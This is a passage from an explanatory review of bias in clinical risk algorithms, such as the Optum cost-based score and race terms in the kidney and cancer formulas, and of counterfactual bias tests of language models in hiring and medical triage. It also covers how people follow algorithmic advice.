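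Doctors had a say in who joined, so they could have corrected the score, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level.

### Changes to such tools since 2019

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and got the same result, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In the company's national data on 3.7 million insured patients, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried predicting an index that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

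Optum nevertheless called the study's conclusion "misleading", arguing that the score was only one element in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. That defence is weak for the hospital in the study, where the doctors' choices barely changed the racial mix, though doctors elsewhere may have done better.

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In their letter, which Government Technology also quoted, the regulators wrote that the program "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". The 84% improvement came from a trial, and the researchers hoped to build it into a later version, so it does not show what any hospital now uses.

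Other vendors checked their own products. Milliman (2020) tested two of its models on data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and found no sign of racial bias under the Optum study's definition. The models use diagnoses, which may partly explain the result. However, the company was evaluating its own models, and the result covers only Medicare patients.

A health system that has only cost data can still reduce the problem by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used synthetic data that the Optum study's researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with all the available information and one without past spending, race, sex or age. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have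 at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the programme had, and it also selected more black patients.

Suppose two women both have diabetes and heart failure. One lives near a clinic and cost her insurer $12,000 last year, while the other cost $5,000 because she rarely gets to a doctor. Past spending helps a model predict that the first woman will again cost more, but she is no sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a model predicts the real outcome (such as illness) better without an input that, after accounting for the other inputs, is associated with a higher proxy (such as cost) but a lower real outcome.

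A newer tool at UC Davis Health in California predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays rather than cost. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested it on 114,311 patients in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. Among patients with the same score, black and Hispanic patients were admitted to hospital more often than white patients, and people from the least healthy neighbourhoods more often than those from the healthiest. The scores therefore still understated the risk for these groups relative to others.

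But at the threshold for contacting patients, the UC Davis model flagged 51% of the black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay and 39% of the white ones. Black patients were about twice as likely to have such a stay, so more of them cleared the threshold even though their scores were understated. Gupta and colleagues credit their framework, which includes staff training and consultation with patients, with making the programme fairer. They did not compare the model with one built without the framework, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

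### Race in the kidney formula

The Optum tool produced a racial gap without using race, but some other clinical formulas included race as an input. The best known of these estimated kidney function. Directly measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is difficult, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was black, because black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine than white participants with the same measured kidney function.

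A small multiplier can matter greatly near a threshold. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. Suppose a white man and a black man of the same age have the same creatinine level. If the formula gives the white man an estimate of 18, the black man's estimate is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, so the black man has to get sicker before his waiting time begins.

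Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, object that the earlier studies did not account for other influences on creatinine, such as diet, and that the formula treated race as biological. They link the formula to later diagnosis and missed transplants among black patients. In September 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations removed race from the calculation and turned to other measurements, including the level of cystatin C in the blood.

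Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) criticize the removal in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. They point out that the race term was there to make the estimates accurate on average for both groups. Before the official change, many hospitals had started giving everyone the result for non-black patients. This made black patients look less healthy than they probably were, which risks wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that policymakers who want more black patients to receive transplants should say so and weigh the trade-off openly, rather than use an estimate they know to be too low. They accept that the version with cystatin C is approximately calibrated without race. The better measurement thus removed much of the conflict, though it requires another blood test.

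Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that black patients had already lost. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to identify black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and correct their waiting times. For example, if a woman's estimated kidney function without the multiplier had fallen to 20 in 2019, but she could not start her waiting time until 2021, she gained two years. A separate reform in 2014 had begun counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis if that came before they joined the list. It helped patients who had spent years on dialysis before being listed, and the gap between black and white patients' listing rates then narrowed.

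In 2021, developers also removed race from a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. They replaced it with a history of chronic high blood pressure, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues consider more accurate for everyone. Coots and colleagues are more cautious because, although the new calculator is about as accurate overall as the old one, its developers did not report accuracy separately by race.

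### Race and unreliable family histories

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, describe a case for keeping race in a clinical algorithm. Doctors use family history to decide who needs early screening for bowel cancer. But a patient may not know what a parent or grandparent died of, or a doctor may not have asked, and earlier studies found that these gaps are more common for black patients. The lack of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a black patient than for a white one.

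The researchers used a survey of 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

Zink and colleagues built one model with standard risk factors and another that added race and let the weight on family history differ by race. In the model without race, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 26% for everyone. In the model with race, it raised them by 80% for white participants and by about 2% for black participants, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Black participants without a reported family history also had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants.

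The model without race underestimated black participants' risk. Adding race raised the proportion of black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. Ranking accuracy barely improved. Given one black participant who developed cancer and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who did 61.1% of the time with race and 60.8% without it.

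Missing family histories probably do not explain the whole difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an affected relative, which doubles their risk from 1.5% to 3%, and the survey misses half of these relatives. The 50 people with a recorded history still have a 3% risk, and the risk among the other 950 rises only to about 1.6%. People with a recorded history would therefore still have almost twice the risk of the others. For a recorded history to make no difference, something else must contribute, such as people wrongly reporting bowel cancer in the family, undetected cancers among the participants, or chance. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history and defined cancer in other ways, and they acknowledge that other statistical effects may play a part. Including race improved the predictions whatever the explanation, but anyone trying to fix the records would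 need to know why it did.

### Why the same history supports different advice

Both sides start from past unequal treatment. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues argue that medicine has long mistaken the effects of racism for biology, and that including race in a formula makes this mistake look scientific. Zink and colleagues argue that unequal care has left black patients with worse records, and that using a formula that omits race means relying on those records as if they were as good as other patients' records.

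The disagreement narrows when the formulas are considered separately, because race stands for something different in each. In the kidney formula it stood for an unexplained difference in creatinine, and including it made black patients wait longer. In the cancer model it stands partly for how reliable an answer on a form is, and including it makes the model more likely to recommend screening for black patients. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues themselves support using race deliberately to counter known inequities, which they call a race-aware approach. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race can do harm elsewhere, for example when the model's target is biased. The Optum tool had such a target, health care costs, and predicting them more accurately would have reproduced the unequal spending more closely.

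The remaining choice is between correcting the formula and correcting the measurement. Cystatin C offered a better way to measure kidney function. No blood test can show what a patient's relatives died of, so a clinic has to work with the answers patients give, at least until it collects better ones. A race term also has drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. It may encourage doctors to think of race as biological, and a patient may object to a computer lowering her priority because of her race, even if the adjustment is accurate on average.

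Leaving race out of a risk model matters more for some medical decisions than for others. Coots and colleagues built two simple diabetes models from a national health survey of about 18,000 people. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for white people. But both models gave the same screening advice to 94% of people, and most of the rest were so close to the screening threshold that they would gain or lose little from a blood test. Including race improved the overall result by only 0.2% on a simplified measure of costs and benefits. The stakes are higher for transplants, because a patient who wrongly loses a place may die waiting.

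Equalising screening rates instead of relying on accurate risk estimates could harm patients. In lung cancer data that Coots and colleagues analysed, 74% of black patients and 62% of white patients had a risk above the recommended 2% screening threshold. To lower the black screening rate to 62%, a clinic would have to raise the threshold for black patients to about 2.6%, denying scans to people who would probably benefit from them.

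### Whether fairness carries over between hospitals

A hospital that buys an AI tool usually relies on tests done elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that read medical images, mainly chest X-rays, stay fair when used on data from other hospitals. These models can detect a patient's age, sex or race from the image and use it as a shortcut. For example, if most young patients in the training data were healthy, a model might treat youth as a sign of health and miss pneumonia in a young patient. Developers can train a model to avoid these shortcuts and get similar error rates across groups on data from the original source, but Yang and colleagues found that this fairness often did not hold on other hospitals' data. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer.

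A tool's fairness may also fail to transfer because the patients in its training data were unusual. One score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure gives black patients a lower risk, because fewer of them died in the data behind it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the black patients who were admitted may have been unusually well cared for. Patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to get onto a cardiology ward, and black patients see one less often. The score could then underestimate black patients' risk at a hospital that mainly serves poor and uninsured people.

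A tool calibrated to a whole region may also work less well for some groups within it. The developers of SCORE2, which predicts heart disease and stroke in Europe, adjusted it to the average risk in each of four groups of countries. In the Netherlands, it still works less well for people on low incomes and people of non-Dutch origin, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025). Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, writing in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* in October 2026, still listed weaker performance in new institutions and populations among the familiar problems of medical AI, and thought it applied to generative systems too.

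### Readmission models in two states

The largest comparison across hospitals concerns patients who return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home. The US government fines hospitals with too many such readmissions, so hospitals use scores to decide who gets extra help on discharge. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) applied three common models to 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. They used one model, from the federal agency that runs Medicare, both as published and after retraining on half of each state's relevant records.

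| Medicare agency's model | Readmissions missed, white patients | Readmissions missed, black patients | Wrongly flagged, white patients | Wrongly flagged, black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, as published | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| Maryland, retrained | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| Florida, as published | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| Florida, retrained | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

Retraining on local data improved accuracy and narrowed all the gaps but did not close them. The gap in missed readmissions in Florida remained large.

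The model missed more of the white patients who came back, and it flagged black patients who did not. Wang and colleagues warn against acting as if the model were therefore unfair to white patients and too generous with help for black patients. Black patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, and some of those counted as false positives may have needed to come back but stayed away because of cost, distrust or difficulty in getting care. A hospital that cut its help to black patients to reduce false positives would be taking resources from sicker people.

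This explanation is plausible but untested. Part of the gap could come from unequal base rates, since black patients had a higher recorded readmission rate (17.1% compared with 13.9% in Florida). To separate the two causes, someone would have to follow up the flagged patients who stayed at home to find out how ill they were.

The gaps in the model's errors between black and white patients also differed from hospital to hospital within each state, and more so in Florida. They generally shrank as the share of black patients rose. The errors were more equal in the Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were black, but these hospitals were in poor neighbourhoods, and both their black and white patients had unusually high readmission rates.

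### The wider evidence

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, commissioned a review of how clinical algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities. Tipton, Leas and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, searched 11,500 records and found 58 studies that met their criteria. Some algorithms reduced disparities, some maintained or worsened them, and some made no difference.

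Whether a formula increased or reduced disparities did not depend simply on whether it included race. Disparities fell when designers used race for a stated purpose, as in prostate cancer screening tools that addressed a history of black men having biopsies that found little. Formulas that included race without a clear reason could increase disparities, and so did some that left race out. A score could also reduce disparities by standardising decisions, as one for allocating lung transplants may have done by leaving less room for doctors' unconscious bias.

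Tipton and colleagues identified six kinds of remedy: removing an input, replacing one, adding one, diversifying the patients in the data, setting separate models or thresholds for different groups, and changing the statistical method. Most attempts improved an immediate outcome, such as the algorithm's calibration for the group concerned. It was much harder to establish whether patients became healthier, since only one of the 58 studies was a randomised trial and many of the others modelled what a change would do. The search ended in February 2023. A more recent paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), describes growing scrutiny of race as an input to models already in use.

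### What patient records leave out

Patient records show an illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 90 of those 100 in the district with plenty of clinics but only 60 in the other. A model trained on diagnoses will predict a risk of 9% in the first district and 6% in the second, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records. Finding the true rate, 10% in both districts, would require blood tests of everyone or of a random sample.

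Coots and colleagues could avoid most of this problem because their national survey had tested participants' blood as well as asking whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. Hospital researchers seldom have that option. Even the Optum study's counts of chronic conditions include only those that doctors had diagnosed. If doctors had missed more illness among black patients, the real gap at equal scores was wider than the reported 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions, and a tool retrained to predict those conditions would still underestimate black patients' needs.

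Information about the patients is also incomplete. The UC Davis team excluded 21.6% of its patients because their score, race, sex or neighbourhood was missing. It found no substantive differences between these patients and the rest, but a programme that works by contacting patients can easily miss people without an address on file. The readmission data omitted anyone who returned to a hospital in another state.

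Researchers also cannot tell from patient records who would have benefited from help they never received. Care-management programmes are based on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, while a moderately ill patient who keeps missing her medication might gain a great deal. A health system could test this by offering places by lottery to patients with similar scores, then comparing the health of those who were and were not offered a place a year later.

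## Experiments on language models and on people who use algorithmic advice

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, about the same patient twice, changing only the patient's income or name, and see whether its recommendation changes. Hospital records don't contain this comparison because they only show what happened to each patient. Most of these experiments test the model alone, with a short, artificial prompt, so the main question is whether the results predict what the model would do in a real company or hospital.

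### How a counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test changes only a name or a stated identity in a CV or medical case and compares the outputs. Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with black-sounding names. The later experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics results used about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

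In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it the basic details of a real vacancy and one invented candidate, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name.

Only the pairs that get different answers reveal anything. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white candidate alone succeeded in 953 pairs and the black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which calculates

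(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. Here it is about 186.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if a model gives different diagnoses to two otherwise identical patients, the change of identity caused the difference, though the test cannot show why. This inference holds only if the model would answer the same question the same way twice, and many models do not. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, and in 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs.

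That instability makes it harder to interpret results such as those of *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swapped the patient's sex in 9,346 cases based on real emergency visits. The five models changed their answers in between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs, and some of those changes were probably noise. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a model changes its answer in 100 of 1,000 pairs and 50 of the changes favour each sex, they may all be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a result in which 80 of them favour men.

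A counterfactual test also mainly detects direct discrimination. If a tool rejects more women because it marks down gaps in employment, changing the applicant's name would not reveal the problem, since the gap remains. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a method that resets protected characteristics and their close proxies, rescores each person, and flags every decision that changes. Correcting the flagged decisions improved the impact ratio considerably, but not enough to meet the legal benchmark, because features that counted as merit still carried information about group membership.

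### The 2024 study of CV ranking

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) is one of the best-known early studies. They added 80 names associated with black men, black women, white men and white women to real CVs, and had three language models rank the CVs against real job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and black names in 8.6%.

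Those percentages measure how often a preference appeared but not how large it was. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the data. For the model GritLM, they took the 50 top-ranked candidates in each case and compared the selection rates of white and black men. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1 across cases. It was below 0.8 in 55.41% of cases and below 0.666, a stricter threshold based on statistical significance, in 20.72%.

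Chance alone would produce some low ratios. If an employer picked 50 people at random from 50 white and 50 black men, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 32% of the time, but below 0.666 only about 3% of the time. So ratios below 0.666 are more convincing evidence that names affected the ranking.

Wilson and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers report the fairness of hiring tools, and found that 21 of 28 sets of results included no measure of uncertainty. They rated the knowledge behind their own estimate as weak, partly because no recruiter reviewed the rankings, although in practice one usually would.

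### Newer models in the bare test

Gao and colleagues found that the preference for white names had disappeared or reversed in every model they tested from 2024 onwards. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by sex (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
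| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model from Meta. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from before 2024. The models that Wilson and Caliskan studied in 2024 still favoured white names when ranking CVs, so the reversal may not extend to that kind of tool.

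### Adding a company and a selective employer

An employer's actual prompt contains far more than a name and a CV. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the extra material affects bias. They started with simple prompts from earlier studies, in which an instruction not to discriminate had removed most bias. They added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, taken from the public careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

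With the simple prompts, four open models from Google and Mistral had gaps of less than two percentage points in interview rates. When Meta's details were added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

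The largest average gap was 12 points. Substantial gaps always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the welcoming language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting every phrase about diversity left the gaps about the same size.

The same gap of 6 percentage points produces a lower impact ratio when an employer is more selective. If a model recommends 80% of black candidates and 74% of white ones, the ratio is 0.93. If it recommends 20% and 14%, the ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

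Removing names from CVs did not eliminate the bias. When anonymous CVs listed membership of a university alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to the historically black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. In 63 cases in which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who read only the explanations would have had no grounds to suspect bias.

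Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found the direction in those numbers that separates, for example, black names from white ones. If black names average 2 along that direction and white names average 6, the method sets every candidate to the midpoint, 4, and leaves everything else unchanged. The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in all their tests. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model cannot use it.

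These results give good reason to distrust a test that finds no bias when its prompts lack realistic context. They don't establish what happens at Meta or General Motors, neither of which took part. The CVs all came from information technology, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, which any real screening tool would have. Adding one could shrink or widen the gaps.

### Does the problem persist in 2026?

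Researchers in 2026 varied other parts of the setting, and their results still depended heavily on what they varied. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the wording of the job advert affected the racial gap in six models. When the advert used coded exclusionary language and the model played a job seeker, black personas scored lowest, at about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men.

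Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymous CVs written for jobs in Singapore. They started with 100 CVs and added languages, hobbies, volunteering and club memberships associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men and tended to rank Malay and Indian women lowest. In one-to-one comparisons with the original CV, the success rates of the best-placed and worst-placed groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points, or 7.2 when the models had to explain their choices.

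Some of these additions could count as qualifications. An employer might reasonably prefer a robotics club to a baking hobby because it may suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of four models in which the CVs differed only in the stated language, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four. They deliberately chose stereotypical markers and warn that the gaps measure how vulnerable a model is to such cues rather than how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

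A Japanese experiment, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), found that five models favoured women even when instructed to ignore the candidate's name and gender. Most of the information about gender came from the name, so hiding it would help. Hiding names would not help against ethnic bias in Singapore, because candidates' languages reveal their ethnicity.

Average results can also hide unequal treatment. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built test cases from real profiles on Malt, the freelance marketplace where they work. They found little average discrimination against minorities, but the model weighted skills and experience differently across groups. For example, a certificate might add 10 points to a man's score but only 4 to a woman's, while women without it score 3 points higher than men without it. If half of each group has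 the certificate, the average scores are equal, but women with it score 3 points lower than men with it.

By contrast, Young and Matthews describe an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of the 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as their names did. Another study they cite, which used 14.8 million prompts, showed that different signals of the same identity, such as a name and an explicit label, can lead to opposite conclusions about bias.

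The choice of measure also matters. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup, ran a demonstration on a matching system in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). The system passed the checks on scores and shortlists but had borderline results for the stability and quality of its rankings. One borderline result came from the neutral version, to which nobody had added a protected characteristic, so that result could not have been discrimination.

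The evidence therefore supports Karvonen and Marks's central finding that a bare test poorly predicts how a model behaves once the setting changes. The direction of bias they observed does not hold everywhere, since minority women ranked last in the Singapore test. An employer would learn most from testing its own prompt with its own adverts and typical CVs, and repeating the test when any of them changes.

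### Clinical cases that differ only in the patient's identity

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. The researchers compared the recommendations with a baseline derived from doctors and with each model's answer to the same case without a patient background, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

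The models also directed patients labelled as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. Unnecessary extra care, such as a psychiatric assessment for someone with a broken wrist, does not benefit the patient.

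Tests on newer models have mostly found smaller effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 705 dental X-rays. Race or sex labels changed some of each model's advice, but the largest effect was less than 6% of one step on the grading scale. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 and two other models showed ten significant differences in accuracy by race or sex with a basic prompt, and none when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning had a less reliable effect on hiring decisions, so hospitals shouldn't assume it removes bias.

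Young and Matthews ran the most careful of these tests. They gave 17 models the same pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes, and compared each patient with a white man in the same case. They also measured how much each model's answers varied when the patient stayed the same. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and no difference in rated pain exceeded one point on a ten-point scale.

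The evidence on treatment is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The two researchers had also written six of the cases with an AI model's help and without review by a clinician, although the other 50 came from clinicians. Differences between the models were far larger. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's choice of software could therefore affect a patient's treatment much more than race did in this test.

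The pain results are consistent with those of Omar and colleagues, who also varied income, housing and sexuality. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be more careful about race and sex than about poverty. Some patient details, such as housing, can also be medically relevant. A doctor might sensibly keep a homeless man with pneumonia in hospital but send home an equally sick patient who has housing, so identical treatment is not always the right standard.

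### When a model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests for language models reward ignoring group identity, even where the law or the facts call for noticing it. Of the 37 earlier sets of test questions they reviewed, 32 took this approach. They call the ability to notice group identity in such cases "difference awareness". For example, a model would get US law wrong if it treated a baseball cap and a hijab alike, because a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an applicant wear the cap but may have to allow the hijab as a religious accommodation.

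The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them the same. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a given country. The other four depend on values, such as whether a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

They use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the share of correct answers among all the occasions when the model distinguishes between groups on either a question of the second kind or, correctly, on one of the first:

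contextual awareness = A/(A + D + E)

Here A is the number of correct distinctions, and D and E count the times the model singled out one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always answers "no difference" would pass every name-swap test but score zero for difference awareness.

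Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompting a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at identifying differences, including factual ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences made the models draw distinctions where none was justified.

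The factual questions are the stronger part of the test. People who reject affirmative action will dispute the answers scored as correct on some of the value questions. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the question sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. The legal questions cover only US law as it stood at the end of 2024. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to how a model would write a letter or advise a manager.

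The two kinds of test are compatible because identity is relevant to some decisions and not to others. A candidate's race has no bearing on whether she can manage a database, so changing her name should not change the model's assessment, but her religion does bear on whether the employer must let her cover her hair. Karvonen and Marks's internal correction would suit the assessment of skills, but if an employer applied it to every use of the same model, the model might lose distinctions needed for decisions about religious accommodation. Their general knowledge test was not designed to detect that loss.

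### People who receive algorithmic advice

All these experiments measure only the model's output, and treating that output as the decision is the framing trap. Green, who later wrote *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, and Yiling Chen studied what people do with algorithmic advice in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They showed online workers short descriptions of real defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Only some of the workers also saw a risk score.

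Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score was also more likely to raise their estimates when the defendant was black and to lower them when he was white. Suppose a participant first guesses 30% for two defendants, one black and one white, and the score puts both at 40%. If she moves to 38% for the black defendant and 34% for the white one, the same advice has created a gap between her estimates.

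In a second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the advice. Participants were poor at judging the accuracy of the algorithm or of their own decisions. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on staff to spot and override bad scores.

A 2011 Kentucky law created a natural experiment with real judges, meaning a change that researchers could study but did not arrange. The law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found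 that the law had a small effect on release rates, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges in mostly white rural counties changed their practice more than those in racially mixed cities, which widened the racial gap across the state even where individual judges treated defendants alike.

For recruitment, the closest experiment is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white, black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at about the same rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time, some even when they thought the advice was poor. Human reviewers may therefore do little to correct a biased tool, although employers and regulators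 often rely on them to do so.

The recruitment result is convincing because the experiment randomly assigned who saw biased recommendations. The people who saw them were otherwise similar on average to those who did not, so the recommendations must explain the difference in their choices. The Kentucky study lacked random assignment. Judges there may have known things about a defendant that the court data omitted, and other changes after 2011 could have affected bail. Albright's comparison of defendants with similar scores reduces these problems but cannot remove them.

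The Kentucky evidence has the advantage of coming from real decisions. In the recruitment experiment, the main candidates were equally well qualified by design, so participants had little besides the recommendation to guide their choice. A recruiter who sees that the recommended candidate lacks a required licence might well ignore the software. The participants also did not have to work with the people they chose or defend a rejection to a manager. An online worker who releases a dangerous defendant in an experiment loses at most a small bonus, without the public anger or election defeat that a judge may face for the same mistake.

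## Interviews and surveys with practitioners and affected people

Interviews can reveal groups and harms that an experiment may miss because its designer chose in advance which names to swap and which outcomes to count. They can also show why a company that has a fairness tool does not use it. They are poor evidence of how common a problem is, since most interview studies involve a few dozen people describing their own work.

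### India and the assumptions of US research

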